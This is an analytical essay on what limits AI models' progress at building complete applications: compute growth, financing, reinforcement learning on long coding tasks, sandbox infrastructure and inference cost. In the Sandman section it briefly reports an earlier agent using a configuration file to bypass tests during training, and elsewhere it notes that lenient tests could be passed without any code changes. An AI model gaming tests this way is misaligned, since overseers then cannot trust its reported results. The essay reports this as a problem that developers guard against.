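Training compute for leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Leading developers can sustain this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. But a share of 12.5% can double only three times before it reaches 100%. After that, a developer's computing power could grow only as fast as chip production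 allowed.

Developers have also made training runs longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI suggests this lengthening could end around 2027. A run that takes most of a year finishes with methods and chips that competitors have already improved on, so at some point developers do better to start later. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth would fall from fivefold to roughly threefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

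### Communication between chips

Chips have to exchange results during training, and adding more chips can't eliminate all the time they spend waiting, because some steps have to happen in order. Each batch of tokens can start only after the model's parameters have been updated from the previous batch, and within a batch, the model's layers have to run one after another.

Epoch AI estimated a minimum delay of 110 microseconds per layer for each batch on eight closely connected chips. A model with 100 layers that trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million would need 250,000 batches, so the minimum delay would add up to about 46 minutes in a run that lasts months.

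Training much larger models involves more delays because they have more layers, need more tokens, and run on chips that sit further apart. Larger batches help, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from each batch. Epoch AI expected these delays to limit training runs to between 3×10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

Spreading a run across a continent need not lower this limit much. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel through 11,000 kilometres of optical fibre, and synchronising the data centres takes two such trips. That leaves time for about 240 million adjustments in 300 days, enough for a run of 6×10³¹ FLOP. The cables must also carry enormous amounts of data, but developers can lay more of them.

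Communication delay comes closest of all the constraints on training compute to Carlini's idea of a law of physics, since no signal can travel faster than light. But even the low end of Epoch AI's range for this limit is 15 times larger than the training run it projected for 2030. The limit also depends on the design of the network and the model, and would rise if developers connected more chips directly, used fewer layers or found a way to train with larger batches.

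### Money

The cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the chip performance a dollar buys has risen about 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the observed fivefold. Most of the growth therefore comes from bigger budgets. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow by only about 50% a year.

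Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the four gigawatts in the EPRI forecast would cost $200 billion. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, in an article about a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. These companies have to raise large sums before they can earn anything, so a shortage of capital may affect them more than others.

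The largest technology companies are under some financial strain too. In June, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position have to borrow or use their savings to keep expanding.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

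### Nesov's argument for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, turns the dependence on budgets into a forecast:

1. Between 2022 and 2026, the computing power of the largest training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year.
2. Chips improve by only a factor of 1.4 per dollar each year, and the rest of the growth comes from spending.
3. On this trend a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nobody will pay the 2030 price unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.
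4. Growth in training compute would then fall to 1.4-fold a year. Systems grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until 2050.

The first premise has held up well. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The site had half a million by May, and Epoch AI's June data showed a million planned for November. For the second premise, Epoch AI's more recent figure is 1.49, which would shorten the 22 years to 19.

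One of several objections readers raised about costs was that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink, making chips much cheaper. Nesov replied that this could happen only once and would save at most 2.8 years. If it happened quickly, it would also add to the growth before 2029, making the later slowdown look sharper.

Another reader estimated growth from chip supply. If chip production grew 1.3-fold and chips became 1.2 times as efficient each year, available computing power would grow about 1.56-fold a year, faster than Nesov's 1.4-fold. Nesov reached a similar figure by dropping the assumption that budgets would stay flat. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could spend around $80 billion a year. If AI budgets grew similarly slowly, the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045.

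Some of the replies pointed to a worse outlook. Chip factories may run short of capacity around 2028 even if investors are still willing to pay. Chips might also improve more slowly once sales stop growing, because progress in chip design needs research money. Nesov thought chips might keep improving at the old rate, because hardware research takes years to produce results and spending from the 2020s could still lead to better chips in the 2030s.

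The third premise matters most, and it is still open. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and now runs at about $40 billion a year. Another year at that rate would bring it to $160 billion. This spending covers serving customers as well as training, but its growth makes a $140 billion system in 2028 more plausible. It doesn't show whether anyone will spend $770 billion in 2030.

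Growth in training compute may slow even if demand doesn't fail. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects investors to wait to see what one system earns before they pay for the next. Larger systems take longer to build, so the time between these investments grows.

Nesov didn't particularly expect the full slowdown, which also requires that reinforcement learning fail to produce worthwhile gains at larger scale and that no other transformative advance arrive before 2045. Even in this scenario, the computing power available for training keeps growing by at least 40% a year.

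### Doing more with the same chips

Better training methods and better data reduce the computing power that a given level of ability requires. Researchers combine this with hardware growth by defining effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method matches the old model using a third of the computing power, the efficiency gain is threefold. Using that method with five times as much hardware is then equivalent to training with the old method on fifteen times as much computing power.

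An article in Epoch AI's newsletter compares several estimates of how fast efficiency improves. Ho and colleagues (2024) and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) both estimated threefold a year. Ho and colleagues got sixfold with newer data, and Scher's median estimate was sixteenfold. The newsletter author guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

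The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. A common method is to find models with similar scores and measure how quickly the computing power used to train them fell. But with few models to compare, this method can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and was trained with about a fifth of the computing power. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold gain every month, or a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

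The more important dispute is whether efficiency would keep improving if hardware growth slowed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. They extrapolated a series of such improvements to 10²³ FLOP and estimated a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from two innovations whose advantage grows with scale.

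If this is typical, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas actually comes from using a few old ones on bigger computers. That part of the progress would disappear if computing power stopped growing. Researchers also need large computers to test new ideas, because many that work in small models fail in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000 depends on a very long extrapolation. They also did not test better data or post-training. Epoch AI's author thinks that better data explains much of the recent progress, since models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Gains from data may depend less on scale, though nobody has shown this.

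One of Nesov's readers guessed that if computing power and hiring stopped growing, the rate of efficiency gains would halve in two or three years. That guess seems more plausible than either extreme.

### How long a thousandfold gain would take

If training compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor e, the time needed for a thousandfold gain in effective compute is

years = ln(1000) / ln(g × e)

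With fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the gain takes about 2.6 years. The table shows what happens if either slows down:

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 2.6 |
| 2× | 3× | 3.9 |
| 1.4× | 3× | 4.8 |
| 1.4× | 1.5× | 9.3 |

If compute growth falls from fivefold to twofold a year, the gain comes little more than a year later, because efficiency still triples annually. Nesov's rate of 1.4 delays it by only about two years if efficiency is unaffected. In the last row, efficiency gains are assumed to depend on compute growth and slow down with it, so the same progress takes more than three times as long as in the first row.

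The evidence therefore points to a rate limit on training compute. Power lines, chip factories and budgets determine when the next thousandfold increase arrives, but they don't set a ceiling on compute. For the very largest runs, the price may also be a cost limit for some years.

The effect of a thousandfold gain on models' ability to build complete applications is much less certain. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, such a gain would remove about two thirds of the reducible prediction error. But developers now also use computing power for reinforcement learning, and the law doesn't describe how much that improves models.

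## Reinforcement learning on long coding tasks

Reinforcement learning can use a model's attempt at a task only after the model finishes and a check scores the result, whereas pretraining can use any code that people have written, even if nobody ever ran it. A model can write and test a single function in seconds, but a complete application may take hours, so the same computing power produces far fewer scored attempts at applications.

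### One training step with a coding agent

Suppose the tennis club's booking application already exists and the task is to add a waiting list. The training system copies the application and the software it needs into several sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an agent can run commands and edit files. The model then attempts the task in all of them at once. Each attempt needs its own sandbox. *BunshinRL* (2026) points out that one attempt's edits could otherwise corrupt another's. The attempts differ because the software running the model picks tokens partly at random.

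*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon scores such attempts. When the agent stops, the system extracts its changes and applies them to a fresh copy of the project in a second sandbox, where it runs the official tests. It leaves out changes to the tests' configuration, because an earlier agent had used a configuration file to bypass the tests. The training algorithm compares the scores within the group and makes the successful attempts more likely. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), one model update uses eight attempts at each of sixteen tasks, which requires 128 sandboxes.

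The score covers the whole attempt. If the agent writes a good database query and then breaks the login page, the algorithm makes the good query less likely too. Good queries turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so these mistakes average out, but only over many attempts.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail result, in bits, is

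H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward gives the most information, one bit, when the model has a 50% chance of success. A four-hour attempt therefore gives at most one bit, while four hours of one-minute tasks could give up to 240.

The real ratio is usually worse, because models succeed less often at long tasks:

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Chance that all 16 attempts get the same result |
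|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | below 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% |

At a success rate of 1%, a group of sixteen attempts has an 85% chance of containing no successes, in which case the model learns nothing from comparing them. On average, it takes nearly seven groups to get one with a success. If each attempt lasts four hours, one useful comparison takes about 430 hours of agent work.

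The same thing happens when a model almost always succeeds. A model that succeeds 99% of the time passes all sixteen attempts in 85% of groups, so it rarely learns from its remaining mistakes. This is a problem for complete applications, which need nearly every requirement to work.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that pretraining offers a model about three bits of new information per token for most of the run. DeepSeek's R1 model generated more than 10,000 tokens in an attempt at a hard mathematics problem and gained at most one bit. Ord guesses that software and research tasks that take a person an hour and a half need about a million tokens of output per attempt. Reinforcement learning on such tasks would then offer around a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. The essay *bits per sample*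 treats information per FLOP as the product of samples per FLOP, which fall as attempts get longer, and bits per sample, which fall when success rates are low.

Ord himself cautions against taking the ratio at face value because it compares the most a model could learn, which may be far more than it does learn. He also notes that some information is more useful than other information. Knowing whether a program works is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

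*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author calls speculative, tries to explain why reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten updates, which pretraining can't do. It suggests that most of the information in pretraining concerns tokens that have little to do with whether the program works, while every bit from a test result is about whether it works. One piece of evidence is that training a model to copy its own successful attempts token by token supplies many more bits than reinforcement learning but works less well.

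The essay also accepts much of Ord's argument. A few bits of well-targeted information can extend a model's existing abilities only slightly, so the model has to succeed sometimes before reinforcement learning starts. Developers try to achieve this with mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the work it will later practise. The shortage of feedback therefore remains a serious problem for applications that a model almost never completes, until other training raises the success rate.

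### Getting more from each attempt

One remedy is partial credit, which scores an attempt by the number of tests it passes. If a model passes each of an application's 38 tests independently with probability 0.9, it passes all 38 only 1.8% of the time. An all-or-nothing score then gives 0.13 bits of information per attempt, and all sixteen attempts fail in about three quarters of groups. With partial credit, an attempt gives about three bits, and a group in which all sixteen attempts tie is extremely unlikely. Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits per attempt even with a finer score, but here a few bits would be a more than twentyfold improvement. The model might learn to pass the easy tests and neglect the one that makes the application usable, so a developer would probably still want to give extra credit for passing every test.

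Checks during the attempt can also help. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) proposes reward models that use a rubric to score the process of a long software task as well as its result. A check every 15 minutes would give a four-hour attempt sixteen scores and show roughly where it went wrong. But the reward model has to judge unfinished work, and if it scores poor work highly, the model being trained will learn to produce it.

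Developers can also choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% makes each attempt almost six times as informative and cuts the share of wasted groups from 85% to 19%. A model that starts on small changes may improve enough to succeed occasionally at larger ones, and it then learns much faster from those. Khatri and colleagues improved the final result by dropping every problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. That threshold may be too low for complete applications, since a model that meets each of 38 requirements 90% of the time will nearly always fail at least one.

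All this assumes that skill at short tasks carries over to long ones, but the evidence on transfer is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. Qwen's success rate on BoxNet, an unrelated task, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, but on many other tasks outside mathematics one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's performance on coding, but not on every other task. Ord expects transfer to be weak, and recalls that when DeepMind trained a system on one Atari game, it usually became harder for the system to learn another.

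Coding tasks have more in common with one another than Atari games do. An application consists largely of queries, forms and error messages that also appear in short tasks, so some transfer from short tasks to long ones seems likely. But short tasks may not teach a model to make early decisions that still work several hours later, because they end before a bad decision causes problems.

### What a fitted ceiling means

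The full curve that Khatri and colleagues fit to their training runs is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate on problems held back from training. The simplified version in the first section wrote C_mid as K and left out R₀, the starting pass rate, and B, which sets how steeply the curve rises. A is still the ceiling for a particular method, with the model and the set of training problems held fixed.

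They then varied the training method to see which parameters changed:

| Change | Fitted ceiling A | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems per update | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger model | Much higher | Passed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the computing power |
| Different formula for weighting the tokens of each attempt | Higher | Faster |
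| New attempts start without waiting for the whole batch | About the same | Much faster |
| 8 to 32 attempts per problem, same total | About the same | About the same |

Repeated runs of the same method gave ceilings that differed by up to 0.015, so the researchers treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

Whether a choice raises the ceiling or changes only the speed is less fixed than the table suggests. After combining the best choices into one method, Khatri and colleagues reversed them one at a time. Most reversals hardly moved the ceiling and mainly slowed learning. Even the more precise arithmetic described earlier, which had raised A when used alone, made little difference to the small model once the other improvements were in place. Apparently several of the changes fixed the same instability, so any one of them could be left out.

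The first row is the most relevant to the claim about future models. A longer output limit slowed early progress but improved the final result, so a developer who compared the two settings after a short run would have chosen the worse one. Building an application takes far more output than solving a mathematics problem, so part of the apparent limit on long tasks may come from setting the output limit too low during training.

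Most of these runs used only mathematics, though. One run combined mathematics and code, and the pass rates on both followed regular curves. Khatri and colleagues left agents that use tools to future work.

### Results on software tasks

Studies from 2026 only partly fill this gap. Cheng and colleagues found that forecasts from the first 200 steps were accurate for mathematics but much less so for coding, where scores fluctuated more during training. They also cite Meta's report that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose by about the same amount each time the number of steps grew by the same factor. This trend shows no ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out, for the reasons given in the first section.

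*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a larger gain on real software. Training on a bigger collection of tasks from public projects raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 22.0% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to existing Python projects. The fine-tuned model beat several others with more than twice as many parameters. The gain is impressive, but scores from before and after training are not enough to show how performance changes as training increases, and the benchmark doesn't test building an application from scratch. None of these studies estimates an upper limit on how well models could build complete applications.

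### The rising price of further training

Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the easy gains from reinforcement learning are nearly over. He read the slopes off charts that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models. On AIME, a mathematics exam, raising the score from about 20% to 80% took roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, or 100 times as much computing power while the model answered. Much of his argument rests on this one exam and on a chart from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on the horizontal axis.

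Low information per attempt doesn't by itself explain such poor returns. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing power per bit as pretraining, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply for each tenfold increase in computing power. The curve would be flatter only if the information gained per unit of computing power fell as training went on, which could happen if models need longer and longer tasks to keep improving.

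Ord's argument about cost is stronger, since it is mainly arithmetic. The early increases were cheap because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total. If pretraining costs one unit, then:

| Reinforcement learning before and after a tenfold increase | Total training cost multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 → 10 | 5.5 |
| 10 → 100 | 9.2 |

A chart from xAI suggested that the two stages cost the same for Grok 4 by July 2025. That October, Ord thought the other leading developers were close to that point, and that one more tenfold increase would end cheap scaling. Models have since improved a great deal at building applications, as the rise from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 showed. This counts against Ord's suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence. It doesn't refute his argument, because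 developers don't publish how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning or what it cost.

If computing power for reinforcement learning grew fivefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take 5.7 years. At Nesov's slower rate of 1.4-fold a year, it would take about 27 years. More efficient methods would shorten both times.

The cost of long attempts can be estimated similarly. Cheng and colleagues used 512 problems in each of their first 200 updates, with sixteen attempts per problem, for a total of 1.6 million attempts. If each attempt at a long software task took a million tokens, as Ord guesses, the same number of attempts would produce 1.6 trillion tokens. That is about a ninth of the text used to pretrain the largest Llama 3.1 model, although chips generate text less efficiently than they process existing text. A large company could afford this, but not for every experiment.

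Long attempts also take time that adding chips can't reduce. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let the model run at most eight updates ahead of the version that began an attempt. Their longest run had 7,400 updates. Under the same rule, a run of that length would need at least 3,700 hours, or about five months, if every attempt took four hours. With four-day attempts, it would need at least ten years. This limit on training speed gets tighter as tasks get longer, but developers could escape it by making fewer and larger updates, generating tokens faster, or finding algorithms that tolerate older attempts.

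### Processors and memory for the sandboxes

The specialised chips that run the model are poorly suited to installing packages, compiling programs and running tests, so training an agent also takes large numbers of ordinary processors. Yan and colleagues report that Amazon's system created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of about 160 machines that provides about three million sandboxes a day, and up to about 380,000 at once.

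That cluster has about 30,000 processor cores, so at peak each core serves around thirteen sandboxes. This works because a sandbox is idle while the model writes its next command. Memory is harder to share, since the files and services the agent has set up must still be there when the next command arrives. The cluster's 250 terabytes come to less than 0.7 gigabytes per sandbox, so DeepSeek has to share memory between sandboxes and reclaim whatever they are not using.

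Yan and colleagues measured where the time goes. In three sets of runs, the chips that update the model spent 65–78% of each step waiting for finished attempts. To find the cause, the researchers traced the attempt whose completion ended each wait:

| Activity | Share of step time |
|---|---|
| Getting a sandbox for the agent | at most 0.9% |
| Getting a fresh sandbox for the tests | 4.5–6.8% |
| Running one test suite | 8–11% |
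| Running two test suites | 38% |

In the runs where this was measured, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their existence waiting for the model, so generating text seems to be the main cause of delay. When Amazon kept test sandboxes ready in advance, the typical wait for one fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but reserved processor time rose to almost two and a half times its previous level, and the experiments couldn't establish that training went any faster once it was under way. Start-up time hardly matters in four-hour attempts, although *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it can dominate short ones.

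Sandboxes cost Amazon only 1.7–4.0% as much as the specialised chips. Even if complete applications raised that ratio tenfold, sandboxes would cost at most 40% as much as the chips. The load could well be heavier than measured, because the measurements come from repairs to Python projects, which usually need no lengthy compilation. Testing a web application may mean starting a database and clicking through dozens of pages in a browser. BunshinRL's measurements already include single commands that take minutes, and the slowest attempts determine how long a round of training lasts. For now, processors look like a modest cost limit, which developers can ease by buying more of them.

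### Finding tasks that run

Each sandbox also needs a task with reliable tests of whether a solution is correct. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) collected such tasks automatically from GitHub, the largest public host of source code. They kept pull requests (changes that programmers propose to a project) that resolved a reported problem and came with tests.

A language model read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, then revised them if the installation failed. The system ran the tests before and after the original programmer's fix. It accepted the task only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and the fix broke nothing that had worked.

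| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Pull requests linked to a reported problem | about 450,000 |
| After filtering | about 153,400 |
| Installed and passed the checks | 21,336 |

Fewer than one in twenty candidate tasks made it into the collection. Much of the loss came at the installation step, where the model found working instructions for only 31% of the projects. That was in 2025, with a model that was modest even then, so a current coding agent could probably install many of the rest. Badertdinov and colleagues found that an agent that tried out commands sometimes did better than fixed instructions, but it used far more computing power. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the collection beyond Python.

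A task that runs can still be unsuitable for training. If the tests demand a detail that the description never mentions, the algorithm penalises correct solutions. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to spot such tests, but it was right only 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common answer. Tests can also be too lenient. When Yan and colleagues ran the tests of SWE-bench Verified on unmodified projects, two tasks passed, so an agent could have earned full marks on them without changing any code. For 15 of the 500 tasks, the official solution passed or failed depending on the conditions, most often on whether the sandbox had internet access.

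More tasks don't always make a better training set. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* compared two older collections and found that the one with considerably more tasks produced a slightly weaker model.

Nearly all of these tasks are repairs. Badertdinov and colleagues accepted only changes to between one and fifteen files, and a pull request rarely contains a whole program. The benchmarks for complete applications have at most 200 tasks each, whereas Cheng and colleagues used 48,000 mathematics problems for a fairly small experiment. Developers can create more complete-application tasks by writing specifications and tests for finished open-source projects, as E2E-SWE and ProgramBench did in different ways. Each of these tasks takes more work to check than a repair because its tests must accept every reasonable design.

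## Computing power and speed while a model works

A model uses computing power every time it runs, and writing a complete application takes a lot. On E2E-SWE, Claude Opus 5 wrote an average of 263,000 tokens per project, according to Ding and colleagues. The model has to finish each token before starting the next, so the work also takes time, and adding chips reduces that time only up to a point.

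### Why writing is slow

To write a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, it takes up 140 gigabytes. A server with eight H100 chips, each reading about 3.3 trillion bytes a second, needs 5.3 milliseconds to read the whole model. The arithmetic for one token, about two operations per parameter, takes less than 0.02 milliseconds at full speed. The processors therefore spend nearly all their time waiting for memory, and the model can write at most about 190 tokens a second.

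Operators waste less of the processors' time by serving many users together. The chips read the parameters once and use them to generate one token for each user. This lowers the cost of each token but doesn't make any user's text arrive sooner. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the chips have less to read.

A language model reads text much faster than it writes it, because it can process thousands of known tokens at once. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran two mid-sized open models as agents on five benchmarks. Writing took 91.0–98.6% of the models' running time when the server had enough memory for every agent's context.

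### The memory a long context needs

For every token in the context, each layer of the model stores two sets of numbers, keys and values. When the model writes a new token, it uses the keys to identify the relevant earlier tokens and then combines their values. Without these stored numbers, it would have to process the whole context again for each new token.

If the imaginary model has 80 layers, each with 8 heads (parallel versions of this comparison) that store 128 numbers per key and per value, one token of context takes

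2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kB

The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last 2 is the number of bytes in each number. A context of a million tokens needs 328 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model itself. The chips also have to read all of this data for each new token, so the top speed falls from about 190 tokens a second to 56.

The larger cost comes from having fewer users to share the server. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 500 for contexts once the model is loaded. That is enough for one user with a million tokens, or for twelve with 119,000 tokens each. The smaller context is typical of real use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. At the median step, the model had about 119,000 earlier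 tokens in its context.

In the same records, output slowed as contexts grew. Codex's median speed fell from about 43 tokens a second with short contexts to 29 at around 185,000 tokens. Claude's stayed between 50 and 54 for most of its range of context lengths and dropped to about 43 near 740,000. But speeds varied widely at every length, probably in part because of the load on the companies' servers.

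Designers can halve the store by keeping each number in one byte instead of two. Some designs also limit most layers to looking back only a few thousand tokens. If 60 of the 80 layers kept just the latest 4,000 tokens, and every number took one byte, a million-token context would need about 41 gigabytes instead of 328. Those 60 layers could no longer directly look up an instruction from the start of the session, so the model would depend on the other 20 to find it. Zhu and colleagues recommend sparse attention for coding agents, in which the model reads only the parts of the store that seem relevant to the next token. This saves reading time, but the whole store must still be kept.

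### Paying for the same text again

A coding agent calls the model again after every command, and each time the model needs the whole context. At the median step in Zhu and colleagues' records, the model took in 875 new tokens and wrote 214. The provider usually keeps the keys and values between steps and charges about a tenth of the normal price for tokens it has already processed. These old tokens still made up 59.5% of the estimated cost at list prices, compared with 29.2% for new input and 11.2% for output.

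This cost grows faster than the length of the task. If each step adds a tokens to the context, then over n steps the model rereads about

a × n² / 2

tokens. A typical Claude Code step added about 1,700. After 100 steps the model has reread 8.5 million tokens, which cost $4.25 at the price of the Claude Opus models in the study. After 200 steps it has reread 34 million, for $17. Doubling the length of the job has quadrupled this part of the bill.

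When the context is nearly full, the harness interrupts its growth by having the model write a summary and continue from that. Zhu and colleagues found at least one summary in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude sessions, which fits with Codex's smaller context window. A summary can leave out something that matters later, such as the tennis club's rule that juniors may not book evening courts. The code stays on disk, so the agent can reopen a file, but it has to know there is something to look for.

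The context window doesn't seem to limit models on projects of a few thousand lines. Ding and colleagues allowed a million tokens of context and turned summarising off, and no run reached the limit. Much larger applications would fill the window, and a developer would then have to either pay more for a longer context or summarise and lose detail.

### What more thinking buys

Ding and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on E2E-SWE at several reasoning settings. From the lowest setting up to "xhigh", both models wrote more tokens and resolved more projects at each level. Opus 4.8 also has a higher setting, "max", at which it wrote considerably more tokens but resolved no more projects. It hit the per-request output limit in only four tasks, so that limit doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

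This is the kind of levelling off that supporters of a ceiling would look for, but it applies to one model. Several others scored well above the 51.9% that Opus 4.8 reached at xhigh, and some of them wrote less:

| Model | Projects fully resolved | Tokens written per project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 208,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 92,600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 175,100 |
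| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 263,200 |

Extra thinking seems to help a model use its existing ability, up to a point, and better training moves that point. A model that has misread a requirement may use the additional tokens to build on its mistake.

Gains from running a model at higher effort can become expensive long before they stop. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at two effort settings on SlopCodeBench, where agents extend their own programs. Excluding tests from earlier checkpoints, the model met all the new requirements at 29.1% of checkpoints on medium effort and 31.6% on xhigh. The cost per checkpoint was $1.33 on medium and $3.87 on xhigh. Over the 196 checkpoints, xhigh cost about $500 more for five more successes, or $100 for each additional success, whereas the successes on medium cost less than $5 each. If the earlier tests count too, the rates are 14.8% and 16.3%, a difference of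 only three checkpoints. The two runs used different versions of the Codex harness, so some of the difference may not be due to effort.

Thinking also takes time, which adding a second server would not reduce. On E2E-SWE, Claude Fable 5's longest stretch of reasoning typically came in its second turn and had a median length of 63,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, that would take 21 minutes, during which the agent runs no commands.

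### The price of an application

Tran and colleagues publish the average cost and duration of each model's work on Vibe Code Bench. These are some of the results from 11 November 2026, shortly before the stricter marking rule lowered all the scores:

| Model | Score | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | $22.13 | 41 min |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.9% | $8.11 | 37 min |
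| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.4% | $6.07 | 35 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.3% | $35.77 | 96 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84.7% | $0.41 | 15 min |
| GLM 5 | 23.4% | $40.27 | 224 min |

Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored almost the same, but Opus cost six times as much and took nearly three times as long. GLM 5 was also expensive and took almost four hours, yet the applications it produced mostly failed. For small web applications like these, price is a poor indicator of quality.

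The harness also affects the price. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% in OpenHands, the harness used for most of the leaderboard, at $26.88 and 76 minutes per application. In Claude Code it scored 77.5% at $6.86 and 19 minutes. Someone building a prototype might well accept the lower score for a quarter of the price.

Automatically testing each finished application costs $10–20, which is more than it cost to write the application with Haiku 5.5. A developer who wants such thorough testing therefore saves less by using a cheap model than the table suggests.

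*AgentTime* (2026) reports preliminary runs on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild programs from their behaviour. Opus 4.8 worked for an average of 85 minutes and GPT-5.5 for 17.5 minutes. These times also depend on each model's harness and its provider's servers, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 itself writes five times as fast. GPT-5.5 may also have stopped sooner, since agents on this benchmark often stop before their programs are complete.

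### When the tools are slower than the model

A faster model would shorten these times, but the agent also has to wait for compilers, tests and file searches. Say that building an application takes 100 minutes, 40 of them in such tools. A model that is ten times as fast cuts the other 60 minutes to 6, and the job takes 46 minutes, a 2.2-fold gain. An infinitely fast model would still need 40 minutes, a gain of 2.5. In general, if tools take a share f of the time and the model becomes s times as fast, then

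gain = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

| Share of time in tools | Gain from a model 10 times as fast | Gain from an infinitely fast model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6× | 5.0× |
| 35% | 2.4× | 2.9× |
| 40% | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 60% | 1.6× | 1.7× |

Measurements of f vary widely. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, tools took between 2% and 29% of the time, and at most about 18% on the software tasks. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found averages of 20% and 35% for two models after the agent's start-up, with single tasks ranging from 0% to 86%. Running tests took up the largest share of the time spent on commands. Zhu and colleagues report a much higher figure for everyday use, 59.8% of the time between a developer's request and the answer. However, they count questions put to the developer and any second agent started by the first as tools. A faster model would speed up the second agent as well, so 59.8% is too high for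 this calculation.

These shares also depend on how fast the model is today. If the model became ten times as fast, a 20% share for tools would rise to 71%, and the tools would become the main thing to improve.

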